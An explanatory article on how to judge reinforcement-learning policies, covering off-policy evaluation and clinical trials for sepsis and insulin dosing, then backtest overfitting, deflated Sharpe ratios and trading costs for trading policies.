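With weighted importance sampling, random doses scored better than the doctors and almost as well as the deep Q-network. The doubly robust estimator rated every policy far above the doctors, including those that never gave drugs and those that always gave the maximum doses. A study that compared only the deep Q-network with the doctors would have found an apparent improvement with either estimator.

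Conservative Q-learning scored 0.29 better than the doctors on average, but its results varied by ±1.43 between runs. The deep Q-network's results varied by only ±0.01, but this consistency does not make the evaluation trustworthy, since random doses scored nearly as well.

The results depended on the reward. When the reward was survival alone, reinforcement learning generally did better than the simple rules. With a reward based on SOFA scores, imitating the doctors won more comparisons than any reinforcement learning method. Conservative Q-learning did particularly well for one group of patients who improved quickly, scoring −1.90 against the doctors' −3.41. But random doses also beat the doctors in that group, scoring −3.14, so this result needs confirmation by another method.

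Luo, Pan and colleagues also tried to improve the estimates of how likely doctors were to choose each dose through calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often events occur. Calibration made some large importance weights even larger, and some of the simple policies still appeared better than the doctors.

The zero-drug result in the AI Clinician study was an earlier reason for similar caution. In *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), Luo used simple policies to help select an evaluation method before judging reinforcement learning for insulin doses. The learned policies performed about as well as clinicians, a much more modest result than the AI Clinician's.

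### Testing at a second hospital

A policy can also depend on one hospital's patients and habits. The AI Clinician's developers therefore tested it on a second database, drawn from units across the United States, which is a stronger test than most single-database studies provide. But this database had more than 10,000 different text labels for prescriptions of one vasopressor, norepinephrine, and the developers excluded 331 of its 459 units because of incomplete records. It also lacked 90-day survival, so they used survival to hospital discharge.

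Jeter and colleagues pointed out that the results for fluids differed between the databases. In Boston, mortality was nearly twice as high among patients who received much less fluid than the policy recommended, but in the second database it hardly changed. The developers replied that the Boston test group was much smaller and its graph noisier. They also noted that the graph averaged the differences between each patient's actual and recommended doses, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

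In *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, Choi, Oh and colleagues trained a modified deep reinforcement learning algorithm on 16,744 admissions to tertiary hospitals and tested it on separate datasets.

Testing a policy on a second hospital's records can reveal that it has learned the first hospital's peculiarities, but it cannot rule out confounding, which may distort both hospitals' records in the same direction. If a policy is moved from intensive care to an emergency department, doctors may also have to decide on treatment before the laboratory results it needs are available.

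### What to ask of a new sepsis study

A hospital considering a learned sepsis policy should ask how many times the developer trained it and how much the results and recommended doses varied between runs. It should also ask how random dosing, giving no drugs, and a program that imitates doctors score when evaluated with the same estimator as the policy. It should ask for results from a hospital whose data was not used to train or choose the policy.

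Recent work recommends or uses some of these checks. Luo's thesis recommends simple baselines and separate results for different patient groups. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimates an AI policy's advantage over clinicians separately for simpler and more complex cases. In the diabetes simulator, Frost and colleagues compared their policies with random doses and an imitation program, and reported 95% intervals.

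A simulator lets developers repeat training many times and measure each policy's result directly. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated sepsis patients from the Boston database and tests policies meant for many patients on simulated patients left out of training. These tests can show whether a policy works across different simulated patients, but the simulator can still be wrong about doses that the Boston doctors rarely gave.

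The AI Clinician's developers, Jeter and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Luo, Pan and colleagues all used the Boston database. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital, so a policy that does well on both may still fail at a hospital with different patients and treatment habits.

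## Testing a policy on patients

A sepsis policy could pass every check on past records, at several hospitals, without anyone knowing what happens when doctors use it. Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment policy as a ladder of six rungs, and the first four need no new patients:

| Rung | Typical evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Doctors and others review the states, actions and reward | Whether the problem is the one doctors face |
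| Identification | Checks of coverage, confounding and missing data | Whether past records can answer the question |
| Estimation | Several off-policy estimates, with uncertainty and simple baselines | How large the improvement might be |
| Stress testing | Other patient groups, rewards and assumptions | Whether the improvement survives plausible changes |
| Prospective study | Silent trials, micro-randomized trials, controlled rollout | Whether using the policy helps patients |
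| Lifecycle | Monitoring and repeated audits | Whether the benefit lasts |

A hospital can describe the sepsis problem soundly and still have too few records of patients who received the recommended doses. Even with enough records, it may find that those doses don't work better, and a better average can hide worse results for older patients. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) addresses the last of these problems by defining four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and assessing the AI Clinician against them.

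A policy that has reached a late stage of testing can still fail the requirements of an earlier one. If it sends patients home too early because its reward favours short stays, a randomized trial that measures only length of stay will not reveal the flaw in the reward.

The fifth rung matters because a system that performs well on past data can still worsen outcomes when it is used on patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert system for acute kidney injury that did so in a real hospital. Zhao proposes that every study name the highest rung it has reached, so that readers do not mistake a simulation for clinical validation.

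### Two large studies of past patients

Doctors may add the drug vasopressin when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, does not raise blood pressure enough, but they disagree about when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), known as OVISS, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a policy to decide every hour whether to start it. They used the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated the policy on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

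The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients at the other hospitals, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting earlier than doctors did, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When treatment matched the policy, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

These patients came from more than 200 hospitals, but their doctors had chosen the treatment, so confounding remains possible. The E-value was 1.46, so a fairly weak hidden cause could explain the association. One such cause could be how soon doctors removed the source of the infection, which the model did not include. The result was also no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights on the parts of the reward.

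Earlier trials give another reason for doubt. *ABC’S of AI* notes that randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), and calls the benefit in OVISS "above expectations". Those trials did not test the timing rule in OVISS, so both results can be right. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomized trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

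VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, has the same limitation. Its developers built it from the records of 3,002 adults, then tested it on 283 patients in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). After weighting for measured differences, patients whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

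Nobody assigned these patients to be treated according to VentPilot's recommendations, so confounding could explain the difference. Doctors may find it easier to keep to the recommended settings for patients who are recovering steadily and would come off the ventilator sooner anyway.

### Running the program silently

In a silent trial, the program runs on live hospital data and stores its recommendations, but the treating doctors don't see them. The hospital can check whether laboratory results arrive in time, how often measurements are missing, and whether the program suggests extreme doses for its current patients. The program makes each recommendation before anyone knows the outcome, so it cannot use information from later in the patient's stay.

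A silent trial also measures how often the program disagrees with doctors, since its advice can change a decision only when they disagree. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, a program's recommendations for past patients matched the doctors' vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time and their fluid decisions 67.6% of the time. Even if doctors followed every recommendation, fewer than one in ten vasopressor decisions would change.

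But every patient in a silent trial receives the doctors' treatment, so the hospital still has to estimate the effects of the program's doses with off-policy evaluation, which has all the problems described earlier.

### How doctors respond to bad advice

Doctors may accept a recommendation, change it or ignore it, so a patient's treatment depends on both the doctor and the program. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out that a sepsis model can reduce deaths only if doctors act on its recommendations. Doctors also have to reject its mistakes. Researchers can use simulated cases to study whether doctors do both, without putting patients at risk.

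Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six sepsis cases, choosing fluid and vasopressor doses before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers had invented the advice, and in two of the six cases it was unsafe, with doses far too high or too low. They asked each doctor whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

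The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior opinion in 92% of the unsafe cases, and did neither in about six. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried to persuade the doctor to change the decision, and succeeded 5% of the time.

If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about eight and let two through. They would also stop about 287 of the 990 safe ones, which would reduce any benefit from the program.

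The study probably overestimates how well doctors catch errors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme definition of unsafe doses could have this effect. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a pilot in which doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, so most errors were easy to recognize. The participants also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the program prospectively.

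Less obvious errors are harder to handle. *Indirect Influences* gave 228 American critical-care physicians complex sepsis cases on paper, for which five experts had already scored every possible treatment. The program ranked treatments by predicted mortality and did not use reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the choice was optimal:

| Who decides | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
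| Physicians shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Physicians shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians shown options to avoid | 42.9% |
| The recommended treatment, always followed | 31.8% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the program would have done alone. When its advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away in fluids or vasopressors, which was usually better. Someone who evaluated only the program would have predicted that it makes care worse. However, the experiment measured agreement with experts, and no patient received any of these treatments.

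### How many patients a trial needs

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients' doctors receive the advice. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including what the records omit. With two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed in each is about

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the policy. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, called 80% power, with a 5% significance level.

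| Mortality without the policy | Mortality with it | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 20% | 18% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 19% | 24,600 |

Reducing mortality from 20% to 18% would save one patient in 50, and a trial needs about 12,000 patients in total to show that improvement. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. If doctors follow the policy's advice in only half of the cases where it would have made a difference, a two-point benefit shrinks to one point, and the trial needs about 49,000 patients.

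Much smaller trials could confirm the larger improvements that some retrospective studies report. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* repeats an estimate that models such as the AI Clinician could cut sepsis mortality from about 13% to about 5%. If that were true and doctors followed the advice, a trial would need only about 200 patients per group.

Some trials need to randomize hospitals instead of patients, because a doctor who sees the program's advice for one patient may remember it when treating the next. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. With m patients per hospital and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 500 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.003, the factor is about 2.5. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by having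 every hospital alternate between periods with and without the program's advice, and comparing each hospital with itself.

### Ruling out a rare harm

Suppose each patient independently has probability p of suffering a particular harm. The chance of seeing no cases in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So if n patients have been treated without the harm, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three.

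Showing that a harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 patients with no cases, or about 47,000 if one case occurs. The trial with 6,000 patients per group could show only that the rate is below one in 2,000, even if nobody given the new policy suffered the harm.

Many harms also occur under current practice, so the hospital needs to know whether the policy makes them more common. Detecting an increase from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 with 80% power takes about 235,000 patients per group. No hospital will run a trial that large before adopting a policy, so for very rare harms hospitals have to rely on fixed dose limits and monitoring after launch.

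### Trials of learned policies

No deep Q-learning policy is known to have improved patients' outcomes in a randomized trial. Zhao, reviewing work through 2025, describes prospective evaluations of reinforcement learning in healthcare as scarce. Researchers are still developing new deep Q-networks for treatment, including one for insulin doses in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026).

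One of the most complete attempts to take a policy through the stages of testing also involves insulin. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a system called RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. Unlike a deep Q-network, it includes a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond. A second part learns to choose doses by trial and error on those predictions while also imitating doctors.

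The researchers first compared the system with 15 doctors on 40 past patients, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. Its average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior doctors. After a second retrospective comparison, they installed the system at a hospital and had experts review its doses for current patients. After these tests, they used it to treat 16 patients, whose average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L.

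This last step had no comparison group. Glucose often improves in hospital as staff adjust insulin and meals, so the trial cannot show how much of the fall the system caused. None of the 16 patients had severe low blood sugar, but the true rate could be as high as 17%. Wang and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept and call for larger ones.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a randomized trial of another dosing program, iNCDSS. The trial included 149 adults at three centres, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025). A systematic review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reports that after five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6%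 with senior endocrinologists, a difference of 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0).

That showed non-inferiority, meaning that the program was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. It did not show that the program was better, but a program that matches senior specialists could still help a hospital that has few of them. The trial ran in 2021 and 2022, before the RL-DITR paper appeared. The review describes iNCDSS as "machine learning-driven", so it may not have used reinforcement learning.

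### Randomizing every decision

A micro-randomized trial randomizes the same person's treatment at each decision. It suits treatments that are harmless, frequent and quick to take effect, such as phone messages. Researchers compare what happened after a message with what happened when they sent none.

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*, by Trella, Zhang and colleagues, describes a registered trial of the app with 79 dental patients in Los Angeles, from September 2023 to July 2024. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt before brushing, and a sensor in the toothbrush measured their brushing.

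Unlike the sepsis policies, this program learned during the trial. Every Sunday it used all participants' data to update its estimate of when prompts help. It was then more likely to send a prompt when a benefit seemed more likely, but still chose partly at random. The estimate came from a linear model, because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn much about each person separately.

Randomizing each person repeatedly produces a lot of information from a small group. A trial that randomized 72 people once and measured each of them once could reliably detect only differences of about 0.66 standard deviations or more. Randomizing each person 140 times gives 10,080 randomizations. If these were independent and half of them led to a prompt, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. The real gain is smaller because one person's decisions are related, and a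 prompt in the morning may still have an effect in the evening.

The trial also shows what can go wrong when a program learns in use. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants. Trella and colleagues had prepared for other failures by registering fallback rules in advance. If the program could not build a new schedule, for example, it chose prompts by a coin toss.

All the participants used the program, so the trial could not compare them with people who didn't. The researchers planned a randomized second phase for spring 2025. Better brushing is also only a step towards healthier teeth. The method would help even less for sepsis, because survival is a single outcome that depends on all the decisions together.

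### Are such trials too slow?

One objection to requiring randomized trials is that they take too long and cost too much. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of vasopressin timing that was expected to enrol 2,050 patients in 16 months. At that rate, a trial with 12,000 patients would take nearly eight years. By then the hospital's patients and its standard of care would have changed, and the developers would probably have a newer policy.

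That trial, VASSPR, also shows how researchers can reduce the cost. Its 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch every month between starting vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute) and at a high one (0.4). Both thresholds are within usual practice. The trial includes every adult with septic shock, and the researchers take most of the data from the hospitals' ordinary records. Doctors can depart from the assigned rule when a patient needs something else.

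A safety board reviewed the interim results in January 2025 and recommended continuing. It could have recommended stopping if one approach had been clearly better. VASSPR compares two fixed thresholds, so it can show whether earlier vasopressin helps but not whether the OVISS policy does better than a simple rule. A hospital group could test a learned policy with the same design.

Such designs still need many patients when the benefit is small. VASSPR has 80% power to detect a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. A relative risk of 0.95, as in the earlier vasopressin trials, would lower mortality from 33.0% by less than two percentage points, and a trial would need about 25,000 patients to detect that.

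Researchers can also choose an outcome that needs fewer patients. ARISE FLUIDS, a trial of fluids and early vasopressors in septic shock, randomized 1,000 patients, according to St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*. Its main outcome was the number of days alive and out of hospital within 90 days, which Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS* describes as especially useful while sepsis mortality is falling. In diabetes, *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a 12-week trial in 84 adults that showed a benefit in HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose. But a better blood test result doesn't always mean a longer life, so researchers need separate evidence that their chosen measure matters to patients.

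Developers can also begin with low-risk decisions. Trella and colleagues list trials of online reinforcement learning for physical activity, weight loss, taking medicines, pain and quitting smoking. Zhao argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible an action is. A health service could therefore let a program learn when to send reminders long before letting one choose vasopressor doses. Success with reminders would show that the software and monitoring work but would provide no evidence about the doses.

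The objection is therefore strongest when a policy is expected to reduce deaths only slightly, because any trial design would need many patients to confirm the effect. If developers claim that their policy prevents a large share of deaths, a trial with a few hundred patients could test the claim, so the objection is weak.

A long trial also requires the developer to keep the policy fixed. Retraining can change the recommended doses, so the results for one version may not apply to the next. Oralytics could keep learning because the researchers had registered the rule for updating the policy, and the trial tested that rule.

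## What a price history can prove about a trading policy

An investor whose trades are too small to move the market can test a policy without a trial, because past prices show what those trades would have earned. A backtest works out each trade the policy would have made at past prices and adds up the profits after costs. This calculation needs no importance weights and doesn't depend on which trades anyone actually made.

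The market has only one price history. Five years of daily prices form a single sequence of about 1,260 decisions, whereas the sepsis study had 17,898 separate patients. Running a program again on the same prices adds little evidence. *MemTrial* (2026) points out that, for trading programs built on language models, repeat runs measure only the program's own randomness, not the market's.

Profitable patterns also tend to fade. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) notes that competition among investors weakens the signals they trade on. The effect of a vasopressor, by contrast, does not depend on how many hospitals use it.

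### How long it takes to recognize skill

Investors often judge a policy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above what a risk-free investment would earn, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A policy that earns 10 percentage points more than a risk-free investment in an average year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

Suppose the yearly profits are independent, with average μ and standard deviation σ. After y years, the standard error of the measured average is σ/√y. Dividing the average by its standard error gives

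μ / (σ/√y) = Sharpe ratio × √y

To differ from zero at the 5% level, the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years has to reach 1.96, so the test needs (1.96 / Sharpe ratio)² years of data. A policy with exactly that many years has only an even chance of passing, because half of all samples come out below average. Raising the chance to 80% takes 7.85 / (Sharpe ratio)² years, where 7.85 is the same constant as in the formula for clinical trials.

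| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 196 |

Daily figures shorten the wait only by giving a better estimate of the standard deviation. An investor with only yearly figures has to estimate it from a handful of numbers, and would need about seven years instead of four. Otherwise, having 252 times as many observations only makes up for daily profits being noisier relative to their average. The average profit per day is 252 times smaller than per year, while the standard deviation is only about 16 times smaller.

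The last row of the table matters when an investor could buy an index fund instead. If a policy earns two percentage points a year more than the index, and the standard deviation of that difference is 10 points, the ratio for the difference is 0.2. An investor would need about a century of data to be reasonably sure that the policy beats the index. A pattern that gives a policy a Sharpe ratio of 1 but lasts only three years will probably disappear before the evidence for it is statistically significant.

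### The best of 1,000 worthless policies

These figures apply to a policy that someone chose before seeing the data. Developers usually try many policies and keep the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated how good the best would look if none had any skill (*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, 2014).

A worthless policy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and its measured ratio over y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Among 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution, about one will be more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The highest draw is a little further out than that on average. For N policies, the approximation is

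expected best ratio = (1/√y) × [ 0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N)) ]

where z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For N = 1,000, the two values of z are 3.09 and 3.38, and the bracket comes to 3.25. With five years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio is 3.25/√5, or about 1.46. Solving the formula for y gives the length of backtest at which the best worthless policy is expected to show a ratio of 1:

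| Policies tried | Best ratio expected on 5 years | Years at which the best shows a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

Holding back the most recent years for a final test helps only if the developer runs that test once. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey and colleagues add that a developer generally knows how markets moved in the held-back period and may design the policy accordingly. A developer who remembers that technology shares rose sharply, for example, can favour them without looking at the test data. The held-back period may also be too short. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against holding data back when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a policy that trades weekly.

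### How deep reinforcement learning multiplies the trials

A deep reinforcement learning project can quickly reach 1,800 trials by combining 30 network settings, five random seeds, three reward formulas and four training periods. If the resulting policies were independent and worthless, the best would still be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 on five years of data. Policies trained on the same prices often make similar trades, so the effective number of independent trials is smaller. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating this number with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns underlie a set of correlated results.

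*CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), an entry in a trading contest, describes a search through 180 random settings for each of eight combinations of algorithm and asset. The developers chose the settings that did best from January 2023 to August 2024. The best of 180 independent policies with no skill would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 over a period that short.

The choice of random seed alone can decide whether a policy looks profitable. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026), one method had a Sharpe ratio of +1.33 with the first seed and −3.06 with another on the same test data. The average over three seeds was −0.76. Reporting only the best run adds to the number of trials behind a result, but reporting the average over seeds fixed in advance does not.

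### Deflating the Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a test. Their measure compares a policy's Sharpe ratio with the best ratio expected from luck:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √( 1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR² ) )

SR is the observed ratio per period, such as a day, and T is the number of periods. SR₀ is the expected best ratio of N worthless policies, calculated as above but with the actual spread of the trials' ratios in place of 1/√y. Φ converts the result to a probability. Skewness describes how lopsided the profits are, and kurtosis describes how often extreme values occur. A policy that earns small steady profits and occasionally loses a lot has negative skewness and high kurtosis, both of which increase the uncertainty.

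Suppose the best of 1,000 policies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.8 on five years of daily data, and the ratios of the trials vary as much as luck predicts. An investor who didn't know about the other 999 would calculate that the ratio is 1.8 × √5, or about 4, standard errors above zero, and regard the result as almost certain. But the best of 1,000 policies would be expected to reach 1.46 by luck alone, so the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 78%. With normally distributed profits, the best policy would need a yearly ratio of about 2.2 to raise that to 95%.

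The result depends on an honest count of the trials. If the developer reports only ten, SR₀ falls from 1.46 to 0.70, and the same policy passes easily. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) offers another correction, a "haircut" that reduces a reported Sharpe ratio to allow for multiple tests. This correction must also account for unpublished tests.

*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) revised the statistics behind these tests. It gives an approximate formula for the uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio when profits are not normally distributed and each period's profit is correlated with the previous period's. If the correlation between consecutive months is 0.2 and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the variance of the average profit is 1.5 times what it would be if months were independent. An investor would then need about 50% more data for the same precision.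 *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) covers markets in which calm and turbulent periods cluster.

A deflated Sharpe ratio of 95% means that luck would produce such a good result about 5% of the time. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* warns against the common mistake of reading it as a 95% chance that the policy is skilful. If very few of the policies that people test have any skill, most of those that pass could still be worthless.

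### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second test asks whether choosing the best policy on past data helps at all. Bailey and colleagues define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the policy with the best results in one part of the data ranks below the median in the rest. They estimate it in five steps:

1. Record the profits of every policy the developer tried, period by period.
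2. Cut the history into an even number of blocks, for example 16.
3. Choose half the blocks and find the policy that did best in them.
4. Rank that policy among all the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat for every way of choosing half the blocks, and count how often the winner ranks in the bottom half.

There are six ways to choose two blocks from four, and if the winner falls below the median in two of those six cases, the estimated probability is 33%. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks from sixteen. If no policy has any skill, the winner should rank below the median about half the time. In one of the paper's examples, the probability was 74%. The winners had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 in the blocks used to choose them, but about 78% of their ratios in the other blocks were negative.

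Bailey and colleagues mention a customary rule of rejecting a policy if its probability of overfitting is above 5%. They also warn that a policy with a low probability of overfitting can still lose money. If all the candidates lose money and one of them regularly loses the least, the estimated probability will be low because the selection works well.

### Five cryptocurrency policies

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to policies that traded ten cryptocurrencies every five minutes and paid a fee of 0.3% on each trade. The researchers trained the policies on data from February to April 2022 and tested them on data from May and June, when the market crashed twice.

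Gort and colleagues used three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, while TD3 and SAC also learn a Q-function to guide it. For each algorithm, they tried 50 of 2,700 possible combinations of settings. They split the training data into five blocks. For each combination of settings, they trained on three blocks and validated on the other two, repeating this for all ten ways of choosing the blocks. For comparison, they also tuned PPO in two common ways, with a single validation period and with ordinary cross-validation. They rejected any policy whose probability of overfitting was 10% or more.

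| Policy | Probability of overfitting | Decision | Result in the test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary cross-validation | 7.9% | Accept | −55.5% |
| PPO, ten splits | 8.0% | Accept | −35.0% |
| TD3, ten splits | 9.6% | Accept | −59.1% |
| PPO, single validation period | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% |
| SAC, ten splits | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten, held throughout | – | – | −47.8% |

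Gort and colleagues concluded that less overfitted policies did better, and that this offered "confidence in possible deployment in a real market". Their table supports this only weakly. The policy with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than one of the rejected policies did, and two of the three accepted policies did worse than holding equal amounts of each asset. With the customary 5% limit, the test would have rejected all five policies.

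The comparison with holding is also unfair. The trading policies sold everything when an index of market volatility rose above 90.1. The researchers set that threshold from the index's average during the two crashes in the test period, so it relied on June 2022 figures that no trader could have known in May. This mistake, called look-ahead, can make any backtest too optimistic.

### Costs and the price of a large order

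Backtests usually deduct a fixed percentage per trade. A policy that trades 19% of its portfolio every day at 0.1% per trade pays about 4.8% of the portfolio a year, while one that trades 1% a day pays about 0.25%. Leaving these costs out favours policies that trade constantly. The contest entry with 180 settings included a cost of 0.2% per trade in training but none in the evaluation, because the contest rules ignored costs.

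A fixed percentage is also wrong for large orders. A fund that buys many shares uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up against itself. Past prices do not include this effect, because the fund's order was not in the market at the time. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, give the rule that best fits observed orders:

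price change = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

An order moves the price by about Yσ√(Q/V), where Q is the size of the order, V the average number of shares traded in a day, σ the daily volatility and Y a constant between about 0.5 and 1. If σ is 2% and Y is 1, an order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 0.2%, and an order for 10% moves it by 0.63%. If the price follows this formula as the order is filled, the average price the buyer pays is above the starting price by about two thirds of the final rise, which is 0.13% for the small order and 0.42% for the large one. A trade with an expected profit of 0.3% before price impact is worth making with the small order but not with the large one, ignoring the cost of selling again.

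Abbade and Costa trained five algorithms on Nasdaq-100 shares, once with a flat fee of 0.1% and once with costs that rise with the size of the order. These are some of the total profits on later data:

| Task | Algorithm | Flat fee | Size-dependent costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling shares | PPO | 34% | 25% |
| Buying and selling shares | TD3 | 24% | 30% |
| Setting portfolio weights | TD3 | 26% | 32% |
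| Trading with borrowed money | PPO | 15% | 9% |

An equally weighted index fund earned 19%. Nearly all the policies in the first two tasks beat it, but every policy that traded with borrowed money did worse. Changing the cost formula also changed the ranking of the algorithms, so a developer who assumes flat fees may choose the wrong one. However, the researchers tested each policy under the same cost formula they had used to train it. The 34% and 25% returns therefore come from two different policies, and the first might have earned less than 25% if it had paid realistic costs.

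The wins over the index are weaker evidence than they look. The test results probably include months from 2024 that Abbade and Costa had also used to choose the settings. They write that they reserved 2025 for the final test, but they report a total profit of 32% and a yearly profit of 19.35% for the same policy, which implies a test period of about 1.6 years. Over 1.6 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.8, far larger than most of the differences between their policies.

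A program can also learn to exploit errors in the backtest. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, warns that policies that do this can fail badly on new data. For example, if a backtest lets a program buy at the closing price after using that price to make its decision, the program may learn to trade on price jumps that come too late for a real order to act on.

### Trading contests

Contests reduce some of these problems because the organizers hold the test data and apply the same rules to everyone. *FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) describes three years of such contests in financial reinforcement learning, with a cost of 0.1% per trade.

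In a 2023 contest, teams' policies traded the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index, first for 15 trading days and then for six. The three winning teams earned 1.05%, 3.50% and 2.35% in the first period, while the index rose 5.42%. In the second period, the best of the three earned 0.04%, while the index rose 0.80%. Wang and colleagues credit the teams with better control of risk, but they also state that the Sharpe ratios they report are wrong, and three weeks is far too short to measure a Sharpe ratio anyway.

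The 2025 contest had a much longer test, from 2019 to 2023. Five of the nine policies entered by the winning teams earned more than the Nasdaq-100's 164.5%. The most profitable policy earned 343%, but at one point it fell 92% from an earlier peak. An investor with $1 million at the peak would have had about $75,000 left, and few funds could keep their clients through such a loss.

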